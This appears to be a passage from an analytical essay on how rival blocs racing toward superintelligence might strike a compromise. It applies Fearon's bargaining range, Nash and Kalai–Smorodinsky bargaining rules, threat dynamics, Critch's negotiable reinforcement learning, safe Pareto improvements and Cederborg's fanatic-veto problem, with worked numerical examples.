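An agreement therefore has to improve on the race. It could avoid danger and waste, spare the parties a gamble they dislike, let them trade things they value differently, or give them a much larger total to divide.

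### Avoiding danger and waste

Blocs that have stopped racing can take more precautions. If the agreement cuts the chance of catastrophe from 0.20 to 0.05, the minimum shares fall to about 40%, 25% and 14%, leaving a surplus of 21%. People with no chance of winning also benefit, even if they get no share of control, because their expected value rises from 8 to 9.5.

Avoiding losses from the struggle has a similar effect. If each bloc would lose 5 points in the struggle, and the agreement prevented that loss but left the probability of catastrophe at 0.20, the surplus would again be about 21%.

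Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows how general this is. Two states dispute a prize that they can divide, and its total value is 1. If they fight, state A wins everything with probability *p*, and the war costs the two sides *c*ᴀ and *c*ʙ as fractions of the prize. War is then worth *p* − *c*ᴀ to A and 1 − *p* − *c*ʙ to B. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between

*p* − *c*ᴀ and *p* + *c*ʙ.

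This interval is the *bargaining range*. Its width is the total cost of fighting, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

Fearon illustrates this with two sides that can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them. Both should therefore prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. Saying that both sides expected to profit from a war isn't enough to explain it, because they could have profited more by agreeing on a division and keeping the $40 they would have spent on fighting.

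The result assumes that the sides can divide the prize finely enough. Fearon thinks they usually can, because they can add payments, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. Control over superintelligence may be harder to divide than land or money. If whoever directs the strongest system can overpower everyone else, a side with 60% of the control might in practice have all of it. The other sides would need some means of defending their shares for those shares to be real.

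The danger may even be so great that everyone should expect to lose by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which two states race although each expects a net loss, because letting the other win would be worse. The paper argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to help, since they leave those incentives unchanged. But both states would gain a great deal from a pause if they could make it binding.

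### When rivals both expect to win

Optimism can eliminate the bargaining range. If both sides in the $100 example are sure they will win, each values fighting at $80, and they cannot both get $80 out of $100.

More generally, suppose A puts its own chance of winning at *p* and B puts its own at *r*. Suppose also that both are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average result. They have no acceptable division if

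*p* + *r* − 1 > *c*ᴀ + *c*ʙ.

The two sides have no deal they would both accept when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%, and the excess is larger than the total cost of fighting as a percentage of the prize. Fighting over the $100 costs 40% of the prize, so the sides can still agree if each puts its chance at 65%, but not if each puts it at 75%. In the lawsuit, the homeowner's 90% and the builder's 60% exceeded 100% by 50 percentage points, while the trial would have cost only 30% of the sum in dispute.

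The three blocs can also overestimate their chances somewhat and still reach an agreement. Their true chances of winning add up to 0.80. If an agreement cuts the chance of catastrophe to 0.05, they can find an acceptable division as long as their own estimates add up to no more than 1.00. But if each bloc overestimates its chance by 15 percentage points, the minimum shares they would accept add up to 126%, so no division satisfies all three.

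Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. In his view, they don't simply share it because they have reasons to bluff about their strength or hide it, which gives their rivals little reason to believe them.

One of his examples is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, so the two estimates added up to nearly 1.5. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise, and might have got better terms if Russia had known about this improvement. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's own claims about the quality of its troops.

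The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argue that mutual optimism cannot lead rational states to war. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that Fey and Ramsay's models let one side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, a state makes a single offer to an opponent without knowing whether that opponent is strong or weak. A generous offer guarantees peace but gives away too much if the opponent is weak.

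Suppose a strong opponent would win a war 70% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time, and war costs each side a tenth of the prize. A strong opponent will then accept 60% of the prize, and a weak one will accept 20%. The state does best to offer 20% unless it thinks the chance that the opponent is strong is above two-thirds. So it may knowingly risk war even with an opponent it thinks is probably strong.

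Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* summarises a study by Bas and Schub in which states have secret allies. Each state counts its own secret allies but can only guess at its opponent's, so the two states' estimates of their chances of winning add up to more than 100%. Unreleased AI systems could have the same effect, since each developer knows its own best system but may have seen only what its rivals have released.

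People also pass up such deals in ordinary politics. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities for and against gun control should each redirect some of their spending to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranges this. One of his explanations is that each side may think its own dollars achieve more than its opponent's.

### Dislike of risk

For many purposes, the first few percentage points of control should matter far more than the last few, although we have so far assumed that each is worth the same. A modest share might be enough for safety, prosperity and self-government, while going from 90% to 100% might mostly give a bloc more of what it already has.

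We can represent this by letting worth rise with the square root of the share, so that a share *s* is worth 10 + 90√*s*. No share is still worth 10 and full control 100, so the default values do not change. But half of control is now worth about 74 instead of 55, so a guaranteed half is much better than an even chance of everything or nothing.

| What the agreement changes | Worth of a share | A | B | C | Surplus |
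|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | In proportion | 50% | 31.25% | 18.75% | 0% |
| Catastrophe falls to 0.05 | In proportion | 40% | 25% | 14% | 21% |
| Only removes the gamble | Square root | 25% | 10% | 4% | 62% |
| Removes the gamble, and catastrophe falls to 0.05 | Square root | 16% | 6% | 2% | 76% |

The figures are rounded. Most of the surplus in the last row would exist even if the agreement did nothing for safety. This surplus also leaves much more room for the blocs to be too optimistic. If each bloc again overestimates its chance of winning by 15 points, the minimum shares rise to only 57% in total.

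The square root is only an illustration, and for some people the value of a larger share levels off much faster. Tomasik imagines an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself. A tiny part of the universe would satisfy her, so she cares almost entirely about whether the deal goes through.

A compromise can benefit every party even if only some of them dislike risk. As Tomasik points out, an insurance company is indifferent to gambles of a few million dollars, but its customers are not, and both gain from the policy. If A still values control in proportion to its share, while B and C value it by the square root of theirs, an agreement that cuts the probability of catastrophe to 0.05 leaves a surplus of about 52%.

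Fearon considers it plausible that most leaders dislike gambling on war, because they usually want to keep their territory and power. He names Hitler as a possible exception. This is only partly reassuring about an AI race, because the people leading it may have got there by taking big risks that paid off.

### Different priorities

Parties can also gain if they care about different parts of the prize. In Tomasik's main example, two movements race to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. Each movement has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

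They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't need. They could also keep some of every species and replace some animals with robots or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each movement then gets 60 for certain instead of an average of 50.

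The same thing can happen with the three blocs, even if they aren't averse to risk and the agreement doesn't improve safety. Suppose A and C assign 90% of the value of control to Earth and 10% to space, while B does the reverse. A then needs only 56% of Earth, C 21% of Earth, and B 35% of space. This leaves almost a quarter of Earth and nearly two-thirds of space, whereas nothing was left over when control was treated as a single good.

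*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) uses its title term for exchanges in which people with different moral views each think the trade serves their own view better than no trade would. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the idea to the far future. In one example, a majority has fairly ordinary moral views and a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much total happiness as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its idea of a utopia while the minority took all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would get a future close to the best they could imagine, even if one group were much smaller.

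Sometimes the groups would not have to divide anything. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such a combination a hybrid good.

"Compromises that beat the default outcome" offers less hope for groups that want as much as possible of one very specific thing. If each extra galaxy is worth as much as the last, and each group has its own best use for it, a compromise may give neither group much more than it could achieve by keeping its own resources. Similar views may make this worse. For example, two people who both value worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

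Forethought also warns that majority rule could block good trades, because a majority might ban something it barely cares about but a minority values highly. A party could also extract concessions by threatening to do things that another party finds horrible. MacAskill and Moorhouse still consider trade the most promising route to a very good future, but they do not think it makes such a future likely.

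### A much larger total

If AI makes the world vastly richer, even a small share could be worth more than everything a party owns today. Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* starts with two actors who each hold half of one unit of resources. If the total grows by 50% and one actor takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15, much less than the 0.5 it had. If the total grows a thousandfold and one actor takes 90%, the other is left with 100, two hundred times what it had.

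Taking everything would also add little for the winner, because 50% and 90% of the larger total both look like enormous wealth from today's perspective. In the 2018 talk, Drexler concludes that trying to do so has a negative expected gain once the risk of conflict is included.

Drexler's charts use logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of resources is equally valuable. This assumption alone doesn't support his conclusion. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies an actor's resources by 1.8, which adds the same amount of utility whether the total is one unit or a thousand. Drexler acknowledges the problem in a footnote. A person with $100,000 a year to spend would care far more about getting $200,000 than about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million a year, but the two differences are equal under logarithmic utility. His conclusion therefore depends on people judging the outcomes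 from their present position and making one large decision instead of a series of small ones.

Under logarithmic utility, growth can still discourage a grab if failure would forfeit the growth. Suppose an actor can have half of the total after growth for certain or try to take 90% of it, and failure would leave it with only what it has today. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 41% when the total grows by 50%, or above 92% when the total grows a thousandfold. But if the loser would still get 10% of the larger total, the threshold is about 73% in both cases. Whether growth discourages a grab therefore depends heavily on how much of the new wealth a conflict would put at risk.

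Forethought gives a reason to bargain before the wealth arrives. People who are already very rich will tend to spend more on the wants that fade most slowly, such as living for thousands of extra years or owning galaxies as collectors' items. An early agreement could satisfy many people with few resources by guaranteeing the things that matter most to them now. Once they have those things, their next wants may be much harder to satisfy.

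### The front-runner's calculation

Each of these gains is smaller, or at least less persuasive, for a party that expects to win. The next table shows the minimum share A would accept as it becomes more confident of winning. The first three rows use the same risks as the earlier example, and in the last row A also believes that racing is nearly safe.

| A's chance of winning | Catastrophe without and with an agreement | Minimum if worth is in proportion | Minimum if worth follows the square root |
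|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 and 0.05 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 and 0.05 | 61% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 and 0.05 | 77% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 0.02 and 0.005 | 95% | 91% |

A bargain is still technically possible in the last row. An essay by IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies international conflict, makes the same point about war. It argues that the likely winner should get a better deal, but that this doesn't explain why the two sides fight, since the weaker side could concede at the start and spare both the damage of fighting. For a coalition against dictatorship, however, conceding more than 90% of control would defeat much of the purpose.

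This is a reason to make the offer before anyone has a commanding lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of China's and notes that the incentive to sign may depend sensitively on that gap. A seven-month lead would matter far more in an intelligence explosion than if progress stays gradual.

A front-runner may in one respect be easier to persuade than its rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause and put safety first. A state with a long lead can pause and still expect to win. Its rival may be more tempted to race, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up.

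When the two are nearly level, both race unless they fear losing control of the AI more than they fear losing to each other. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to be stable. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the 15% is estimated from expert surveys that asked somewhat different questions.

These results are consistent with the table because a pause lets the front-runner keep its lead, while dividing control means giving up some of that lead. A government could therefore be willing to slow down but still refuse to share control.

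### Goals that resist division

Some goals make a guaranteed share unattractive at any stage of the race. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half of all matter would then be worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so this person would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare. If all three blocs valued their shares this way, the minimum shares they would accept would add up to about 151% of the total, even after the agreement had cut the probability of catastrophe to 0.05.

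They could still gain by holding a lottery for full control instead of racing. At the lower risk of catastrophe, A would accept a 40% chance of winning the lottery, B 25% and C 14%, which again leaves 21% to share out. As a modest precedent, Fearon reports that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid costly wars. But a lottery for control of the world would still end with a single ruler, so it could remove the danger of the race without preventing a dictatorship.

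Status causes a different problem, because only one party can be first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. In this model, if ψ is 1, an equal division is worth zero however large the total becomes, the same as if both states had nothing. Real governments are unlikely to be that extreme, but weaker rivalry could still distort their choices. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable.

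Drexler would address the problem of status by making everyone richer without changing their ranking. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he imagines billionaires who build starships while the world's poor have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who want to keep their place, but it doesn't satisfy a state that wants to overtake the leader.

People hold some other goals sacred, and offering them money to compromise on these can make them less willing to do so. Tomasik mentions disputes over holy land and Iran's nuclear programme. He adds that people seem more willing to give way if the other side makes a concession on something it holds sacred. For example, a religious movement that considers artificial minds blasphemous might reject a larger share of the profits from them, but accept limits on its own practices if others accept limits on building such minds.

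The desire for power over other people is probably the hardest to accommodate. Drexler concedes that it remains a problem even under great abundance. People can become wealthy without making anybody else poor, but they can't be obeyed unless others have to obey. A compromise could offer someone who wants power honours, high office or a galaxy of their own, and some would accept. Those who insist on ruling unwilling subjects want what the other parties are trying to avoid, so the other parties would have to be strong enough to go ahead without them.

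## How the terms of the compromise get chosen

Parties that all want a compromise may still want different ones. The default values rule out deals that would leave a party worse off than the default outcome, but they don't determine which of the remaining deals the parties choose. For example, when an agreement cuts the three blocs' risk of catastrophe to 0.05 and leaves them a surplus of 21%, bloc A would accept as little as 40% of control but could get as much as 61% if B and C settled for their minimum shares.

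A deal is wasteful if some other deal would be better for one party and no worse for anybody else. Deals that are not wasteful make up the *Pareto frontier*, where one party can gain only if another loses.

Tomasik draws a frontier for his deep ecologists and animal welfarists. If *x* is what a deal is worth to the welfarists and *y* is what it is worth to the ecologists, with 0 for defeat and 100 for complete victory, the best deals lie on the curve

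*y* = 100 − *x*²/100.

The ecologists lose little from the first concessions to the welfarists. They lose 4 points when the welfarists go from 0 to 20, but 36 points when the welfarists go from 80 to 100.

Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight, so the default values are 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists. Both sides then gain from any deal on the curve that gives the welfarists between 20 and 44.7. Tomasik points out that once one side has fixed its demand within this range, the other can only accept what is left or ruin the deal. At any point in the range, neither side can gain by changing only its own demand, so self-interest doesn't determine which deal they reach.

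### Nash's rule and a rival

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their default values. This is the *Nash bargaining solution*. Here are some of the deals on Tomasik's curve:

| Welfarists get | Ecologists get | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 30 | 91 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
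| 33.3 | 88.9 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 118.5 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |

The product is (*x* − 20)(20 − *x*²/100). It peaks where 3*x*² − 40*x* − 2000 = 0, which gives *x* = 33.3 and *y* = 88.9. A deal that leaves either side at its default value scores zero, so the rule favours deals from which both sides gain.

The rule also doesn't require comparing one party's happiness with another's. If we measured the ecologists' values on a scale ten times as large, every product would be ten times as large and the same deal would win. This is useful because each of the three blocs has its own scale.

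The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule in 1975. It picks the deal on the frontier that gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum gain, meaning the most each could gain if the other got only its default value. The maximum gain is 24.7 for the welfarists and 16 for the ecologists. Each side gets about 55% of its maximum, in a deal worth 33.5 to the welfarists and 88.8 to the ecologists, almost the same as under Nash's rule.

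The two rules diverge more if something limits what one side could have gained. Suppose the sides learn that no deal can give the welfarists more than 35. Nash's rule still gives them 33.3, because the lost deals were not going to win anyway. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule they drop to 30.2, because their best possible gain is now 15 instead of 24.7. People disagree about which response is more reasonable, and each side has an obvious motive to prefer the rule that favours it. (Davidad's plan for safer AI includes software, a bargaining solver, to search for acceptable terms.)

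### The terms follow power

If the two movements are equally likely to win, both default values are 50. Nash's rule then gives the welfarists 60.8 and the ecologists 63.1, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives them 60.8 and 63.0. So switching rules hardly affects the welfarists, but raising their chance of winning from 20% to 50% gains them more than 27 points.

Tomasik accepts this consequence, although he says we may not like it. Those with more power will get more of what they want in a compromise, even though people may feel that everyone deserves an equal say. A party that expects to grow stronger therefore has a reason to wait. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce the suffering of wild animals could grow a great deal, so he wouldn't settle early for small concessions. But waiting is risky. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and two years later it was worth less than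 that on the stock market.

A party can also get better terms if it has something the other side wants. In another of Tomasik's examples, one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and a rival wants staples. The paperclip maximiser has twice as much power, so we might expect it to get two-thirds of the resources. But if the rival can build staples with paperclips inside them, it can offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources, and both could end up with more of what they want.

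When there are more than two parties, some can also make a separate deal. A and B might divide control between themselves and leave out C, even if C would have accepted a small share. Tomasik notes that economists have several competing rules for such cases, and these rules can produce different divisions.

### The low-bar objection

People with no chance of winning are in a much weaker position than C. If the same agreement gives them no share of control, it raises their expected value only from 8 to 9.5. They are more likely to survive but will still live under somebody else's rule. A critic can fairly object that beating the default is a very low bar for a deal that most of humanity would have to live with.

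Including these people in the bargaining would help them a little. When the three blocs bargain alone, Nash's rule splits the 21% surplus equally, adding about 7 percentage points to each bloc's minimum share (40% for A, 25% for B and 14% for C). They end up with about 47%, 32% and 21% of control. If everyone else joins as a fourth party, and values control in the same way, that party gets about 4%. It gets even that much only if its refusal would send everybody back to the race. In practice the blocs could sign without it, so it might get nothing.

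Defenders of a compromise have at least three replies. One is to add a *guaranteed floor*, a minimum that everyone must receive whatever their bargaining power. Suppose the floor is 40, the value that the earlier example assigned to a world where power stays spread out. Giving the people with no chance of winning enough control to reach 40 would take about 36% of all control, but the blocs have a surplus of only 21%. If worth rises with the square root of the share of control, the same floor takes about 13%, and the surplus is 76%. So whether the surplus can cover a decent floor depends heavily on how quickly extra control becomes less valuable to the blocs.

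Another reply is to give everyone's interests equal weight, regardless of power. On Tomasik's curve, the sum of the two sides' values is highest when the welfarists get 50 and the ecologists get 75. That works badly if the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, because they would lose 5 points by signing. Adding up values also requires a common scale, which Nash's rule was designed to avoid.

The philosopher David Gauthier would change the starting point. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he argued that parties to a fair bargain may not count gains they made by making others worse off. If a thief takes a bicycle and offers to rent it back cheaply, the owner is better off renting it than walking, but on Gauthier's view the bargaining should start with the bicycle back in the owner's hands. He also made the practical argument that people have little reason to keep a bargain once the coercion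 behind it has gone.

In the AI race, this would exclude whatever a bloc expects to gain by ruling people against their will. If we start everybody at 40 instead, a deal that leaves most people at 9.5 is clearly unfair. But bloc A still expects 44 from racing and will refuse anything less. If worth rises in proportion to the share of control, getting A to 44 and the other three groups to 40 is impossible, because it would take about 147% of control. If worth rises with the square root of the share, it takes about 54%, leaving 46% to divide.

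A floor is probably the most practical of these replies, because the blocs can agree to one without giving up anything they expected from the race, as long as the surplus is large enough to provide it. Gauthier's rule is more useful for judging a deal than for getting the front-runner to sign it.

### Threats

Because the terms depend so strongly on default values, a party can gain by making the default worse for another party. Suppose the ecologists and welfarists are evenly matched, and the ecologists commit themselves to sabotage if the talks fail. The sabotage would lower the welfarists' default value from 50 to 30 and the ecologists' own by 5 points. Under Nash's rule, this threat raises the compromise's value to the ecologists from 63.1 to 70.9 and lowers its value to the welfarists from 60.8 to 54.0, even though the sabotage never happens.

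If the welfarists respond with an equally damaging threat, both default values drop to 25. The rule then gives the welfarists 59.0 and the ecologists 65.2, close to the terms they would have reached without threats. But if the talks break down for some other reason, both sides get a result half as good as before.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* treats threats as one of the main reasons to doubt that trade between moral views will lead to a very good future. In its example, Bob cares a lot about animal mistreatment and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

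According to the essay, threats could destroy most of the future's value even if carrying them out used only a small fraction of all resources. On many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good things, and some harms may take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them. People with better moral views may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

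MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think preventing such threats is worth large sacrifices. They aren't sure that a legal system that could do this would be stable or acceptable to everyone, and they admit they haven't studied the problem closely. Researchers have published little on it, partly because they worry that spreading the idea will lead to more threats.

A bargaining rule could instead make threats less profitable. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes a procedure in which each player chooses a fallback strategy, and the two fallbacks together determine the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the players can't agree. The post suggests kinder fallbacks as a possible way forward but leaves the problem open.

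### What division rules do to arming

Economists have studied a similar problem in disputes over land, oil and water. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas 2006) explains that spending on weapons or lawyers changes both the disagreement point and the set of deals available. Each side arms to get better terms, but the money it spends on weapons can no longer be shared.

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two equal countries in this position. Each starts with some of the resource, uses part of it to make arms, and puts the rest into a disputed pool. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole pool, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total arms. If they settle, they divide the pool by an agreed rule, make different goods from their shares, and trade.

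The paper compares Nash's rule with two others. *Splitting the surplus* gives both sides equal gains over war. *Equal sacrifice* leaves each side the same amount short of its best possible deal. This resembles Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule but equalises amounts instead of fractions.

The next table shows the model's results for two countries that start with 100 units each. The elasticity of substitution is 3, so the two countries' goods are fairly good substitutes and trade brings moderate gains.

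| How they settle the dispute | Each spends on arms | Each ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 50 on average |
| Splitting the surplus | 41 | 83 |
| Nash's rule | 37 | 90 |
| Equal sacrifice | 31 | 97 |

Because the countries are identical, all three rules divide the pool equally. The rules differ in how much a country could gain by arming a little more than its rival. Splitting the surplus rewards extra arms the most, so both countries buy more of them and have less left to share. When the gains from trade are large enough, equal sacrifice leads to complete disarmament, because a country's best possible deal then no longer depends on how well it would do in a war.

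Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, found the same advantage for equal sacrifice in a model without trade. They concluded that norms against threats, which can look like empty rhetoric, may reduce the losses from a conflict.

This gives even a front-runner some reason to prefer a rule that rewards strength less, if it can agree to the rule before everyone spends heavily to improve their positions. For AI, improving a position could include cutting safety work to pull ahead before the talks. But the result is clearest when the two sides are about equal, and a bloc that is far ahead would lose more from such a rule. The model also covers only one period. Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that war could become attractive over a longer time if victory removed the need to arm against the same rival again.

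### When the parties make different predictions

Disagreement about the odds can prevent a deal, as it did in the lawsuit, but it can also make one possible, because people who make different predictions can bet on them. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) works out the consequences for two parties who build a machine to act for both of them, such as two nations that share one powerful AI system.

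In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them and a whole cake is worth 30. The robot's camera will show the cake with a red or green tint. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

They could tell the robot to cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each. Or they could tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each of them then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

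A robot that gave Alice's and Bob's interests fixed weights could not carry out this plan. With equal weights, it would cut the cake in half whatever its colour. Critch proves that, to avoid missing such opportunities, the machine must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1. This ratio of nine to one in Alice's favour is enough for the robot to give her the whole cake.

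A government that thinks advanced AI is nearly safe and one that thinks it is very dangerous could agree to proceed faster if the next models pass a set of tests, and to slow down if the models fail. Each would expect the results to favour its own position.

The bet looks worse to an onlooker. Whatever the cake's colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, so together they get 30 instead of the 40 they would have had by sharing. They prefer the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds.

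Repeating it could also concentrate power. If the robot sees three red cakes in a row, and both owners treat each colour as an independent event, Alice's weight becomes 729 times Bob's. An agreement meant to prevent dictatorship would need to limit how much control anyone can lose this way.

Critch lists other gaps. The result alone doesn't ensure that each party gets at least its default value, because a machine that serves only Alice can also be Pareto optimal. The result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but Alice should change her mind if she learns that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't. To get a larger weight, a party may also exaggerate how well it would do without a deal.

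### Improving a default that nobody can predict

Sometimes the parties cannot tell what the default outcome would be. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. If each driver expects the other to swerve, both expect to win and will reject any compromise that gives them less than winning would.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for agreements that avoid this problem. In their set-up, each party sends a representative to bargain for it and cannot or will not assign probabilities to what the representatives will do. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes the representatives' instructions so that nobody ends up worse off, however the representatives would have played the original game.

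*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. The second driver has an extra option, to concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives that driver more. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, and no other outcome totals more than 6.

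Before they play, the drivers sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the agreement will determine what they do. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second swerves and the first pays the second 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots between crashing and both swerving, with a 5-in-12 chance of a crash.

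| What they choose | Original result | Result under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 on average |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new number is half the old one plus 2.5. This keeps the results in the same order and the differences between them in the same proportion, so a driver who would have dared in the original game has just as much reason to write "dare" now. Both drivers can therefore want to sign even if they disagree completely about who would have backed down.

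The same approach could help with threats. Two governments that can't agree on which of them would back down might still agree to make a clash less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the approach to parties that bargain through computer programs. If the programs' usual choices lead to a wasteful result, they renegotiate to one that is better for both sides.

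Such an improvement isn't always available. If we remove the option to concede, the payoffs in every result except the crash total 6, the most the drivers can achieve. Even with side payments, they can't raise one driver's payoff in any of those results without lowering the other's, so those payoffs must stay as they are. To keep the incentives the same, the crash must then stay at −9 too.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest getting around this with an outside bettor. The drivers always choose a result with a total payoff of 6 and use payments between them to reproduce the original game's incentives. If both write "dare", they owe the bettor 24, the difference between 6 and the total of −18 from a crash. The bettor pays them in advance for the chance to win 24, and they keep that payment whatever happens. But the scheme needs somebody with no stake in the outcome and no control over it, who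 would be hard to find in a struggle to control superintelligence.

The drivers may also disagree about which of several safe improvements to use. In experiments on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make choosing between them harder. A safe improvement does little to reduce unfairness, since the driver who dares while the other swerves still comes out ahead.

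It also depends on trust, because the drivers must believe that the agreement will bind them and that they will play the new game as they would have played the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements that rest on promises others can check afterwards. Checking afterwards may be enough when the parties will meet again and can punish a cheat, but it offers much less protection if breaking the promise lets one of them take control.

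## Why the test is a large majority and not everyone

In the game of Chicken, a safe improvement only had to leave two drivers no worse off. If an agreement on AI had to be a Pareto improvement for about eight billion people, anyone who would be even slightly worse off could veto it.

Giving everyone a veto would protect some vulnerable people, but it has two serious problems. Some people want things that no agreement could give them without harming somebody else, and people who would benefit from an agreement can pretend that they wouldn't.

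### Fanatics with a veto

Thomas Cederborg raised the first problem in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) and the debate that followed. He was writing about proposals for an AI that acts on behalf of humanity as a whole. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes one such proposal, in which delegates represent billions of people as they would be if better informed, and negotiate and vote on what the AI does. Davidad suggested protecting individuals by letting the delegates choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. Cederborg replied that no such improvements would exist.

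A religious fanatic who counts any gain to heretics as a loss would object to almost any useful change, because it would help some heretic somewhere.

One reply is that the others could compensate the fanatic. Suppose there are nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes. Everyone gains 1 from each cake they get, but the fanatic also loses 1 for each cake a heretic gets. Giving each heretic one cake and the fanatic eleven makes everyone better off, because each heretic gains 1 and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2.

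But the share of the cake that fanatics must receive grows with their number. If each fanatic subtracts all the heretics' cake from their own, a single fanatic must receive at least half of the total. Nine fanatics must together receive at least 90%, and 99 fanatics at least 99%. Giving everyone a veto therefore rewards spite. Cederborg expects that if everyone could be bribed, the people who were hardest to bribe would dominate the outcome.

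His main answer is that no compensation would make some people accept an outcome they object to. He imagines Bob, who believes that anyone as powerful as a superintelligent AI has a duty to punish heretics. Bob would rather have no superintelligence than let one that neglects this duty, and is therefore unethical, decide the fate of the world. Offering him more cake doesn't change this, because he objects to who is in charge. Dave, a heretic, strongly objects to being punished. Bob and Dave are enough to rule out every Pareto improvement, however many options the AI has.

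Bob might change his mind if he knew more and thought longer. But everyone like him would have to change their minds too, and Cederborg thinks that among billions of people, at least one would not.

Changing the baseline may not help either. Suppose we compare each option with a world in which the AI exists but never acts, so that Bob can no longer object to its existence. Cederborg then imagines a second Bob, who doesn't think an inactive AI is in charge of anything but objects as soon as it does something without punishing heretics.

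The default outcome is a different baseline because it may include a superintelligence that somebody else controls. A compromise could still leave Bob worse off by cutting the chance of catastrophe from 0.20 to 0.05, if his own side has no chance of winning and he thinks rule by an unethical AI is worse than a catastrophe.

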